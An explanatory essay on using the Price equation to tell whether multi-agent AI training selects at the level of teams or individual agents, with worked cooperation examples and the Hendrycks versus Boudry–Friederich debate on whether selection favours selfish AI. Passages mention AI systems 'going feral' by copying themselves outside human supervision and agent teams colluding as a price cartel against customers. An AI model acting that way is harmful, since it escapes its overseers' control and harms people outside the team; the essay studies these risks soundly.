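# Using the Price equation to find the level at which multi-agent training selects

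## What does it mean for training to select at a level?

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, is a formula from evolutionary biology that accounts for how the average of a trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. Biologists use it, among other things, to separate the effect of competition between groups from the effect of competition within them. In multi-agent training, several AI agents learn in an environment where each agent's actions affect the others. This training also changes the average traits of a population. For example, the agents may cooperate more or less at the end of training than they did at the start. The Price equation might therefore show whether a training method favours agents that help their team or agents that gain at their teammates' expense.

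### A team of ten agents

Suppose ten agents form a team. Each follows a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, which in practice is usually a neural network. The agents act together for a period called an episode, and the environment gives out numerical rewards, which the learning algorithm tries to increase. In this game, each agent makes one choice per episode. It can cooperate by giving up 1 unit of reward so that all ten agents, itself included, receive 0.3 each, or it can defect by doing nothing.

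Each payment costs an agent 1 and brings the team 3, so the team gains 2. The agent that paid gets 0.3 back and ends up 0.7 worse off. If all ten agents cooperate, each earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns 0. But an agent earns 0.7 more by defecting, whatever the other nine do.

Games with this structure are social dilemmas. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, define a social dilemma by three conditions: the collective does better when an agent cooperates, an agent can at least sometimes do better for itself by defecting, and every agent prefers general cooperation to general defection. The ten-agent game meets all three. Economists call it a public goods game and have long run it with human players. In the standard version, four players each hold 20 tokens, and whatever they put in a common pot is multiplied by 1.6 and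 split evenly. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points to a reversal in how contributions relate to earnings in that game: players who contribute less than the rest of their group earn more than the rest, but groups that contribute more earn more than other groups. The level at which training selects depends on which of these two relationships the training method responds to.

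The level at which training selects depends largely on which reward the developer gives the learning algorithm. Under individual reward, each agent receives only what it earned itself. Under shared reward, every member of the team receives the same number, computed from the team's result. Cooperating in the ten-agent game lowers an agent's individual reward by 0.7 and raises the team's average by 0.2, so training discourages cooperation under individual reward and encourages it under shared reward. Willis and colleagues describe schemes in between, where each agent keeps a fixed fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among its teammates. In the ten-agent game, cooperating raises an agent's reward after this redistribution once agents keep less than 0.3 of what they earn.

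Trained agents do fall into these traps. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes mutual defection as a frequent result when agents learn independently from their own returns with unmodified rewards. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared individual and shared reward in nine games. In one, Clean Up, apples grow only while some agents stop picking to clean a river. The mean return there was 0 under individual reward and 970 under shared reward. In a game about over-harvesting, Willis and colleagues added players one at a time, each learning from its own reward. The apple patches survived with two to four players, but groups of five to seven stripped them bare and nothing grew back. The proposed explanation is that the picker gets the whole benefit of an apple while the whole team shares the loss of regrowth, so the picker's share of that loss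 shrinks as the team grows.

You can't always tell from a game's rules whether it is a dilemma. In a third game in the same study, some mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward everybody. Even a purely self-interested agent does best by eating the mushrooms that reward everybody, because eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so the game is not the dilemma it appeared to be. The researchers learned this only by training policies and measuring their rewards in different mixtures.

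### Selection among teams, agents and actions

Selection requires that individuals differ, that later individuals resemble the earlier ones they were copied from, and that some kinds leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in 1970 without mentioning genes. An individual's fitness is its contribution to the next round of the population. In training, fitness is separate from the reward an agent earns, and the training method determines how much fitness that reward produces.

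*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small working case in which twenty language-model agents answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of the output and ignored errors, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because this model's short answers to hard sums tend to be wrong. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, which rules out strategy as the cause. In a neutral condition, where agents were removed and copied at random,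 accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that the rewording step may favour careful prompts by itself.

Those twenty agents competed as individuals. Once agents work in teams, the developer has to decide which comparisons to make. The figures below follow from the payoffs of the ten-agent game.

| Cooperators in a team of ten | Reward of each cooperator | Reward of each defector | Team average |
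|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose there are two teams of ten agents, one with six cooperators and one with four. A method that selects whole teams discards the poorer team and copies the richer one, so cooperation rises from 50% to 60%. A method that selects single agents ranks all twenty by their own reward, keeps the top ten and copies each once. The top ten are the four defectors from the richer team and the six from the poorer one, so cooperation falls to zero.

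Now suppose one team has eight cooperators and the other has two. Half the agents still cooperate, but ranking all twenty individually now keeps exactly the ten members of the richer team, and cooperation rises to 80%. Defectors still earn 1 more than their cooperating teammates, but the gap between the teams is now so large that a cooperator in the richer team earns more than a defector in the poorer one. Biologists call the degree to which like individuals end up together assortment, and here a change in assortment alone has reversed the result. So knowing that a method copies single agents is not enough to predict whether it will favour selfish ones. The same difficulty arises with population-based training, which replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones.

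Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, have a network try out actions and then adjust it so that those that earned more than expected become more likely. These methods don't copy agents, but the actions vary and the more successful ones become more common. If the ten agents learn this way from individual reward, cooperating earns an agent 0.7 less than defecting, so it becomes rarer. If the reward is the team's average, cooperating earns 0.2 more, so it becomes more common. It is debatable whether this counts as selection when no agent leaves offspring, but we can still ask at which level it acts.

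### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The level of selection matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because of an argument that evolution will work against this effort. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, even if the agent has no selfish intent.

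Hendrycks's argument starts from Lewontin's conditions. There will be many AI agents, adapted to different jobs. New ones will resemble old ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what worked. Some designs will spread further than others. Hendrycks concludes that selection will operate on AI, and cites the Price equation to justify applying evolutionary logic here, since the equation contains no biology. Hendrycks then argues that an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to perform better, and companies that refuse to use it will lose to companies that do. Altruism does evolve in animals, through reciprocity, kinship and competition between groups, but Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to make AIs altruistic towards one another and not towards humans.

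In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating. What evolves depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. On this account, Hendrycks establishes selection in a minimal sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, with no breeder in charge. Commercial competition does not by itself make selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some dogs are bred to fight and an army could breed AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about the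 danger if AI systems ever "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

For an ordinary training run, the reply seems right on its main point, since the developer writes the copying rule. But a breeder's rule can select for something the breeder didn't intend. A developer who ranks twenty agents by reward, hoping for a productive team, can end up with ten defectors. Something similar happened with real models in the market that charged for output length, which produced wrong answers that nobody wanted. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make the related objection that people breeding complex AI systems can judge them only by outward behaviour, and that such tests are poor at catching rare catastrophic failures. Rana and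 Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that the distinction between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### When the team's gain is someone else's loss

A training method that favours agents that help their team can harm people outside it. Suppose the ten agents set prices for ten shops, and "cooperating" means holding a price high, which loses the shop some sales but lets all ten charge more. The payoffs could be the same as those in the table. Selection between teams would then favour the best-organised cartel, at the customers' expense, while competition within the team would protect customers by giving each agent a reason to undercut the others. Pilgrim and colleagues cite experimental work by Yingtao Tian in which two market agents coordinated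 their prices using strategic guidance written by a language model.

Hendrycks makes a stronger version of this point, arguing that competition between groups rewards kindness within each group but worsens relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. Hendrycks adds that once humans contribute nothing to a team of AIs, teams that include humans will lose to teams that don't. That last step depends on a forecast about how capable AI becomes. Even without the forecast, a reward computed from the team's result leaves out everyone outside the team unless the designer includes them. Evidence that a method selects for helping the team is therefore evidence only about how agents will treat their teammates.

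Kramer and Meunier (2016) recount in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that, until the second half of the twentieth century, many biologists did not distinguish between selection among groups and selection among individuals. They assumed that selection among groups would easily prevail, or that selection among individuals would by itself produce traits that serve the group. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to spare the group's food supply. George C. Williams and other critics answered that an animal that ignored this restraint would leave more offspring than its neighbours, so the restraint should disappear from the group. By the end of the 1960s most biologists had given up on group selection as an important force. The defector's advantage of 1 in every row of the table illustrates the critics' point, which is sound but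 does not settle whether that advantage outweighs the differences between groups. Price's equation reopened the question because it divides the total change into a part between groups and a part within them, and either part can be larger. In the 1970s W. D. Hamilton, whose theory of kin selection had been a leading alternative to group selection, used the equation to show that the two approaches were formally equivalent. Kramer and Meunier find that the dispute has since moved away from whether group selection happens at all, and that biologists now argue mainly about this equivalence and about whether groups can have adaptations of their own.

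## How does the Price equation separate change within groups from change between them?

Price worked out the equation while checking Hamilton's theory of how altruism evolves. As Lehtonen recounts in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, Price confirmed Hamilton's main results and found that the same mathematics describes altruism, spite and any other trait under selection. The first version appeared in *Selection and Covariance*, a two-page paper in which Price (1970) applied it mainly to genes but also to students. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, even if nobody's IQ changed. If IQs do change during the course, the equation needs a second term to account for that. Training can change a population of agents in the same two ways, by copying some agents more than others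 and by altering the agents themselves.

### Deriving the equation

Let z be an agent's trait and w its fitness. In the examples below, z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, so the average of z is the share of cooperators. Fitness in these examples is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round. Copies can differ from their parent, so let Δz be the average trait of an agent's copies minus the agent's own trait. E(…) is the average over all agents in the current round, and w̄ and z̄ are the average fitness and trait.

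An agent with fitness w supplies w members of the next round, and their average trait is z + Δz. The average trait in the next round is therefore the sum of w(z + Δz) over all agents, divided by the sum of w. Dividing both sums by the number of agents turns them into averages:

new average trait = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄

The change in the average trait, Δz̄, is this new average minus z̄. Multiplying everything by w̄ gives

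w̄ Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄ z̄ + E(w Δz)

The first two terms on the right are the definition of the covariance of w and z, so

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

This is the Price equation for a population without groups. Dividing the right-hand side by average fitness gives the change in the trait itself. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) avoids this division by measuring fitness relative to the average, so that w̄ is always 1.

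The covariance is the selection term. It is the average, across agents, of each agent's difference from the average fitness multiplied by its difference from the average trait. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. It also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. Selection therefore has no effect on the average trait if all agents have the same trait or if the line is flat. Gardner stresses that this does not assume a straight-line relationship. Even if the line fits individual agents badly, its slope multiplied by the variance gives the exact effect of selection on the average trait.

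Luck can also produce a covariance. If a developer copies agents at random, cooperators will leave more copies than defectors in some runs and fewer in others. Gardner therefore defines fitness as the expected number of copies, averaged over all possible outcomes. In practice, this means repeating a run several times before drawing strong conclusions from its covariance.

E(w Δz) is the transmission term, which covers all change that does not come from some agents leaving more copies than others. In training, it includes random mutations of a network's weights and whatever an agent learns between rounds of copying. In the language-model market described earlier, accuracy rose even when the experimenters copied agents at random. Random copying does not favour accurate agents, so any systematic part of that rise belongs in this term.

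The transmission term weights each agent's Δz by its fitness. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the example of very sick animals that would pass on a badly distorted trait if they bred. They never breed, so they add nothing to the term. Frank also gives a version of the equation in which all parents count equally in the transmission term and the selection term absorbs the difference. Both versions add up to the same total but divide it differently, so transmission terms from two training runs are comparable only if they were calculated with the same version.

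The derivation assumes that every member of the new round descends from a member of the old one. A training method that adds freshly initialised agents breaks this assumption. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that accounts for these newcomers. If they make up a tenth of the new round, the ordinary equation gives the change among the other nine-tenths, and the newcomers contribute a tenth of the difference between their average trait and the old population's.

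The equation holds for any population because its derivation uses only the definition of an average, but it predicts nothing without further assumptions. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to advising a football team to win by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replied that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is useful as a definition of selection. Price had conceded in 1970 that the covariance offers no advantage for numerical calculation but a large one for reasoning about evolution. In a training run, the developer can record every agent's trait and number of copies. The lack of predictions is then a smaller drawback, because the developer already knows how the average changed and wants to know why.

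### Adding groups

Price left groups out of the 1970 paper, noting that group selection would need more complex mathematics. A follow-up paper in 1972 supplied that mathematics, which applies the same equation twice, first to whole groups and then to the members of each group.

Treat each group as if it were a single individual. Let Z be the average trait of its members and W their average fitness. The equation for groups is then

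w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

Here ΔZ is the average trait among all the copies that a group's members leave, minus the group's own average. As Frank points out, this definition still works if the copies scatter into any number of new groups, provided that someone keeps track of which group each one came from.

A group's average can change because some members leave more copies than others, or because copies differ from their parents. These are the same two causes as before, so the one-level equation applies inside each group:

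W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) within the group + E(w Δz) within the group

Putting this into the last term of the equation for groups gives three terms:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z) within each group) + E(w Δz)

The first term is selection between groups, which is positive when groups with more of the trait have higher average fitness. The second is selection within groups, which is negative when agents with more of the trait leave fewer copies than their teammates. The third is the transmission term, averaged over all agents as before. The substitution also shows that what counts as "transmission" depends on whether one starts from groups or from agents. Competition among teammates looks like a change in the group's trait during copying if one records only group averages.

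When groups differ in size, the first two terms must weight each group by its number of agents, so a group of fifteen counts three times as much as a group of five. Lehtonen shows that this weighting is unnecessary if one calculates both covariances over individual agents. The first covariance then uses the average fitness of each agent's group, and the second uses the difference between the agent's own fitness and that average. The results are identical, and this method may be easier to apply to a training log with one row per agent.

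Hamilton took up the two-level equation in a 1975 essay on human social behaviour, *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*. *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011), a post on a history-of-ecology blog, reproduces the passage in which he credits Darwin with the underlying problem. Darwin had seen that courage and self-sacrifice should lose out within a tribe, but that the tribes with the most of these qualities should beat the others. He left this conflict unresolved, and Hamilton called it the starting point of the essay's argument. The two-level equation can be used to calculate the change due to selection within tribes and the change due to selection between them, and the sum gives the net effect.

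### Two groups of ten

Take two groups of ten agents, one with eight cooperators and one with two. An agent's fitness is 2 + 5p, where p is the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if the agent cooperates. Each cooperator therefore adds 0.5 to the fitness of everyone in its group, including itself. Copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators |
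|---|---|---|
| Fitness of each cooperator | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness of each defector | 6 | 3 |
| Average fitness | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Copies left by all cooperators | 40 | 4 |
| Copies left by all defectors | 12 | 24 |
| Share of cooperators before copying | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cooperators among the copies | 76.9% | 14.3% |

Average fitness over both groups is 4, and the average share of cooperators is 0.5. The first group is 1.2 above average in fitness and 0.3 above average in cooperation, and the product of these differences is 0.36. The second group is below average by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.36. The between-group term is the average of the two products, which is 0.36.

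To calculate the within-group term, we compare each agent with its own group's averages. In the group with eight cooperators and two defectors, each cooperator's fitness is 0.2 below average and its trait value is 0.2 above, so the product of the two deviations is −0.04. Each defector's fitness is 0.8 above average and its trait value is 0.8 below, so the product is −0.64. The average product across the ten agents is −0.16. In the other group, two agents have a product of −0.64 and eight have a product of −0.04, so the average is also −0.16.

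The two terms add up to 0.20. Dividing by the average fitness of 4 gives a rise of 0.05 in the share of cooperators, from 50% to 55%. Counting the copies directly gives the same answer, since cooperators leave 44 of the 80 copies.

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls in each. It still rises in the population as a whole, because the more cooperative group held half of the original agents but supplies 52 of the 80 copies. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox.

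Imperfect copying can cancel this gain. If one in ten copies of a cooperator turns out to be a defector, the transmission term is −0.22 and the total is −0.02, so the share of cooperators falls to 49.5%. Selection still favours cooperators as much as before, but a developer who looked only at the final share might wrongly conclude that the method selects slightly for defection.

Groups must also be weighted by size. If the first group had fifteen members and the second five, with the same 80% and 20% shares, the between-group term would be 0.27 and cooperation would rise by 2.4 percentage points. Weighting both groups equally would wrongly give a rise of 5 points.

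The equation also accounts for the earlier example in which a developer keeps and copies the ten best-rewarded of twenty agents. Every survivor has a fitness of 2 and every other agent a fitness of 0. When the teams had eight and two cooperators, everyone in the richer team survived and no one in the poorer team did. The between-group term is 0.30, and the within-group term is zero because teammates all had the same fitness. When the teams had six and four cooperators, only defectors survived in either team. The within-group term is then −0.48 and the between-group term is −0.02. The between-group term is negative even though the more cooperative team earned more reward, because six of the ten survivors came from the poorer team. The calculation has to use fitness because using reward instead would have made the between-group term positive.

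### How assortment decides the outcome

In the two-group example, an agent's fitness depends on its own trait and on its group's average trait:

w = 2 − cz + bZ, with c = 1 and b = 5

The cost of cooperating is c, and b is the benefit of being in a group where everybody cooperates. Substituting this into Cov(w, z) gives −c Var(z) + b Var(Z), where Var(z) is the variance of the trait across all agents and Var(Z) is the variance of the group averages. Dividing by Var(z) shows that selection favours cooperation when

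bR − c > 0, where R = Var(Z) / Var(z)

Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection theory, and they call R relatedness. R measures assortment as the share of the trait's total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mixture of cooperators and defectors, and 1 when no group contains both. In the example, Var(Z) is 0.09 and Var(z) is 0.25, so R is 0.36. The left side of the rule is 5(0.36) − 1 = 0.8, which is positive, and multiplying it by Var(z) recovers the total of 0.20.

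Lehtonen writes the two selection terms with the same quantities. After dividing both by Var(z), the between-group term is (b − c)R and the within-group term is −c(1 − R). Stronger assortment therefore increases the difference between groups and leaves fewer defectors able to exploit a cooperator. The next table keeps the same fitness rule and ten cooperators but divides the cooperators differently between the two groups.

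| Cooperators in each group | Between-group term | Within-group term | Share of cooperators after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.64 | −0.09 | 63.8% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 55% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | −0.21 | 48.8% |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 43.8% |

Cooperation spreads only if R is above 0.2. The payoffs are the same in every row, but the direction of change reverses when one cooperator moves from the first group to the second, so that the groups have seven and three cooperators instead of eight and two.

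Kin selection and group selection are equivalent because they divide up the same covariance, and Gardner concludes that biologists' long debate over which of them explains altruism had little substance. The kin selection version measures how much an agent's trait lowers its own fitness and how much having partners like itself raises it. The group version compares groups with one another and members with their teammates. Both give 0.20 in the example. People can agree on the arithmetic and still dispute whether a positive between-group term amounts to group selection.

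Despite the name "relatedness", the rule needs only a statistical association between an agent's trait and its group's, not family ties. Hamilton made this point in the 1975 essay, in a passage quoted in *Hamilton on group/kin selection*, where he describes kinship as one way among others for altruists to end up helping altruists. Animals that stay near their birthplace, for example, will mostly meet relatives even if they form no groups. A developer can create assortment among software agents by filling each team with copies of one policy. R is then 1, the within-group term disappears, and cooperation spreads in this game whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

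Some assortment is present even when groups form at random. Lehtonen notes that an agent is part of its own group's average, so R is about 1/n in random groups of n agents. With groups of ten, R is about 0.1 and 5R − 1 is −0.5, so defectors gain. With groups of four, R is about 0.25 and cooperators gain, because each cooperator's contribution of 1 raises each member's fitness by 1.25, including its own, and so returns more to the cooperator than it gave up.

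To separate altruism from this kind of self-interest, biologists often leave the agent out of its own group's average. Cooperating in a group of ten then has a net cost of 0.5, because the agent gets half its payment back. The other members' cooperation has a benefit of 4.5. Relatedness to the other nine members is 0.289 in the eight-and-two example, so the rule gives 4.5(0.289) − 0.5, which is again 0.8.

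The share of cooperators can rise in one round and fall in the next, because the outcome depends on how the copies form new groups. If the 80 copies from the eight-and-two example scatter at random into groups of ten, R falls to about 0.1, and the share of cooperators will tend to fall in the following round. Keeping the two original groups apart doesn't preserve the gain either, because the share of cooperators falls within each group in every round, and the overall share can never be higher than the share in the more cooperative group. Cooperation can last under this fitness rule only if something keeps recreating the differences between groups.

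*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) simulates a public goods game in which conflict between groups helped contributions recover after an early fall. The simulation had twenty groups of twenty agents. Each agent followed one of 27 rules for how much to contribute, given what the rest of its group contributed. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies within their group, and groups sometimes fought, with the winner's members repopulating the loser's site. Average contributions started at 50% of what agents had, fell below 10% within about twenty generations, and then climbed to around 80%. Zhang and Perc used the variance of contributions within and between groups as a proxy for the strength of selection at each level. Contributions fell while the variance within groups was relatively large, and recovered as the variance between groups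 grew from almost nothing to about 0.12.

Agents using the rule that took over contributed nothing unless the other members gave more than half on average. Above that point they gave more as the others gave more, and they gave everything only when all the others did. This made them hard to exploit in mixed groups and fully cooperative in groups where everyone used the rule. When agents could only contribute a fixed amount, cooperation never became established under the same conditions. Larger groups and more migration between groups both reduced cooperation, as one would expect if they make groups more alike. The variances are only a rough guide because they don't measure how strongly contributions affected fitness. Zhang and Perc used them because the Price equation becomes hard to analyze when there are many strategies. A developer with complete records could calculate the covariances directly.

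### Splitting bacteria into very small groups

*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the assortment alone can reverse the direction of selection, using two engineered strains of *E. coli*. When an antibiotic is present, most cells of the cooperating strain burst and release an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down. The few that survive can then grow again. The other strain, the cheaters, make no enzyme and do not destroy themselves. In a mixed group, the cheaters recover first and take over. In a group of only cheaters, nothing removes the antibiotic and the population stays suppressed.

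A robotic system diluted a mixture of the two strains and spread it over plates with 384 wells, so that each well received only a few cells. The number varied at random around an average that the researchers set. The cells grew for 48 hours. The robots then took the wells with growth, diluted them to a common density, let them grow briefly, added the antibiotic and waited another 44 hours. They pooled the survivors, and a cell counter measured the share of each strain.

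When the two strains started in equal numbers, the cooperators' share rose if wells began with fewer than 1.5 cells on average and fell if they began with more. The payoffs to the strains stayed the same, and only how often cooperators and cheaters shared a well changed.

Wen and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model. In it, wells founded only by cooperators produce as many cells as wells founded by both strains, but the mixed wells produce only cheaters. Wells founded only by cheaters produce nothing. The figures below follow from that model, with each occupied well weighted equally.

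| | Average of 1 cell per well | Average of 2 cells per well |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied wells with only cooperators | 38% | 27% |
| Occupied wells with only cheaters | 38% | 27% |
| Occupied wells with both | 24% | 46% |
| Between-group term | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Within-group term | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards, from 50% | 61% | 37% |

Going from one cell to two shrinks the between-group term by less than a third and almost doubles the loss within groups. In this model, the two terms cancel at an average of about 1.4 cells, close to the 1.5 that Wen and colleagues report. If every well received the same mixture of strains, the between-group term would be zero and the cooperators' share would only fall.

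Wen and colleagues measured the total change directly but calculated the two Price terms from the model rather than measuring them in each well. The evidence that the total changes sign is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of each term. The cooperators' gain also persisted over several rounds of splitting and pooling. A separate test over three rounds of antibiotic treatment showed no sign that the cooperating strain had lost its self-destruction gene, which would have turned it into another cheater.

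The outcome depended on fitness as well as assortment. With an average of two cells per well, a stronger dose of antibiotic helped the cooperators. Wells with only cooperators still released enough enzyme to recover fully, but mixed wells did not, so the cheaters in them produced fewer cells.

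## When does a between-group term not show group selection?

In the public-good example, the between-group term was 0.36 because cooperators raised the fitness of everyone in their group. The same figure can appear when no agent affects any other. Suppose there are again two groups of ten agents, one with eight carriers of a trait and the other with two, but the trait now helps only its carrier. It might, for example, be a better way of steering through a maze that each agent runs alone. An agent's fitness is 2 + 4z, so carriers leave 6 copies and the other agents leave 2, whoever their teammates are.

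The group with eight carriers has an average fitness of 5.2 and the other group has 2.8, as in the public-good example. The between-group term depends only on these averages and the share of carriers in each group, so it is again 0.36. The within-group term is now +0.64, because carriers have higher fitness than their teammates. The total is 1.00, and the share of carriers rises from 50% to 75%.

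Few biologists would call it group selection when one group does better only because it contains more agents that would do well anywhere. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the example of deer. If speed helps each deer survive, a herd that happens to contain many fast deer will outdo a herd of slow ones, even if a herd's average speed makes no difference to its members. George C. Williams had called this a "fortuitous group benefit" before Price published the equation. It would be different if lions chose which zebra herd to attack by judging the herd's average speed, because a slow zebra would then be safer among fast ones. Shelton and Michod take this second example from the philosopher Elliott Sober.

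Frank points out that the group labels in the equation need no spatial or biological meaning, so a developer could group agents by serial number. If half of a large population carries the maze trait and the developer divides it at random into groups of ten, chance differences between the groups will make the between-group term about 0.1. A small positive between-group term is therefore not, by itself, evidence of teamwork.

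Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson avoid this problem by counting agents as a group only if they affect one another's fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha objects that a tiny influence then makes a huge difference to the amount of group selection. Suppose the maze runners' fitness is 2 + 4z + 0.01Z, so that teammates affect it very slightly. They now count as a group, and group selection rises from zero to 0.361, although almost all of that still comes from individual advantage.

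### Separating an agent's own trait from its group's

In 1987 the biologists Heisler and Damuth described a method, contextual analysis, that deals with the maze example directly. It is a regression that predicts each agent's fitness from its own trait and its group's average trait:

w = a + b₁z + b₂Z

The coefficient b₁ compares agents that have different traits but belong to groups with the same average, while b₂ compares agents with the same trait in groups with different averages. On this approach, group selection occurs only if b₂ differs from zero. The public-good example gives b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 5. The maze example gives b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 0, so all the selection is individual.

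With exact copying and groups of equal size, the two coefficients also divide up the total change:

w̄ Δz̄ = b₁Var(z) + b₂Var(Z)

In the same notation, the between-group term of the Price equation is (b₁ + b₂)Var(Z), and the within-group term is b₁(Var(z) − Var(Z)). The b₁Var(Z) part of the between-group term comes from agents' own traits, and it appears as a difference between groups only because carriers are unevenly spread among them. In the maze example, this part is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, which is the whole between-group term. In the public-good example, it is −0.09, so the between-group term (0.36) is smaller than the group effect (0.45).

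Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, chose contextual analysis over the Price equation for this reason. They studied water striders, insects whose males harass females for matings. They measured the aggression of 30 males and put five males and five females in each of six pools, three with relatively peaceful males and three with more aggressive ones. Over three weeks, the peaceful pools produced about three times as many offspring as the aggressive pools. They calculated a male's fitness as his share of his pool's matings multiplied by the pool's number of offspring. Fitness rose with a male's own aggression (standardised coefficient 0.393) and fell with the average aggression in his pool (−0.485).

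Because the researchers decided which males went into which pool, conditions in the pools can't have caused the differences in average aggression. That makes the group coefficient more convincing than in wild populations, though it comes from only six pools. The coefficient for a male's own aggression is weaker evidence of a cause, since aggressive males may have got their matings because of some other trait.

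Contextual analysis fails when every group is uniform. If a developer fills each team with copies of one policy, every agent's trait equals its team's average, and no regression can separate b₁ from b₂. Shelton and Michod faced this problem with colonies of green algae, each descended from a single cell. They instead used a cell's counterfactual fitness, which is the fitness it would have if it lived alone. They attribute a trait to group selection if it helps the colony but would harm a solitary cell. When a trait would serve a solitary cell just as well, its success in a colony is no evidence of group selection. As a colony evolves into a true organism, its fitness can be high while the counterfactual fitness of its cells falls to zero.

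The same comparison would work for the maze runners, because they could run the maze without a team. It is harder to apply to a task such as passing a ball, which an agent can't do without teammates.

### When every group does equally well

Contextual analysis also has a problem case. Suppose a developer gives every team the same number of places in the next round, and teammates compete for them. Let fitness be 4 + 4(z − Z), so that an agent does better the more its trait value exceeds its team's average. In the team with eight carriers, each carrier leaves 4.8 copies on average and each of the others leaves 0.8. In the team with two carriers, the figures are 7.2 and 3.2. Both teams leave 40 copies in total.

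The two groups did equally well, so the between-group term is zero. But contextual analysis gives b₁ = 4 and b₂ = −4, which implies group selection against the trait. The table compares the three examples, all with groups of eight and two carriers.

| | Public good | Maze | Equal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 2 − z + 5Z | 2 + 4z | 4 + 4(z − Z) |
| Average fitness of the two groups | 5.2 and 2.8 | 5.2 and 2.8 | 4 and 4 |
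| Price: between-group term | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Price: within-group term | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Contextual: group's trait | 0.45 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Contextual: agent's own trait | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Share of carriers afterwards | 55% | 75% | 66% |

Biologists call the equal-places case soft selection. The negative coefficient describes a real effect here, since an agent with strong teammates competes with them for a fixed number of places and so leaves fewer copies than it would with weak ones. But Okasha considers it "virtually axiomatic" that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level, and many biologists therefore count this result against contextual analysis.

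Much of the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. Shelton and Michod report that Sober and the philosopher Earnshaw both trace it to two incompatible definitions. Users of the Price equation mean that some groups do better than others, while users of contextual analysis mean that an agent's fitness depends on the kind of group it is in. Gardner defends the Price definition, arguing that contextual analysis still treats the individual as the thing selected and so does not describe group selection in any traditional sense. Okasha examined the problem cases for both methods and concluded that neither can clearly be said to separate the levels of selection.

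A developer doesn't have to settle the definition, because the two methods measure different things and both can be applied to the same records. Contextual analysis comes closer to showing whether agents help their teammates, since it correctly finds no help in the maze. However, b₂ reflects both how agents treat one another and how the developer allocates places. In the equal-places case, the agents might never interact while they act. Running the same regression on reward instead of fitness would help show whether the agents harmed one another or the copying rule merely made them compete for places.

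### An identity or a model?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has a broader objection, which applies to both methods. The Price equation is true of any population, so its truth is not evidence that its terms describe what happened. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation's regression coefficients are meaningful only under restrictive assumptions, and that overlooking this has done "real damage" to the study of social evolution.

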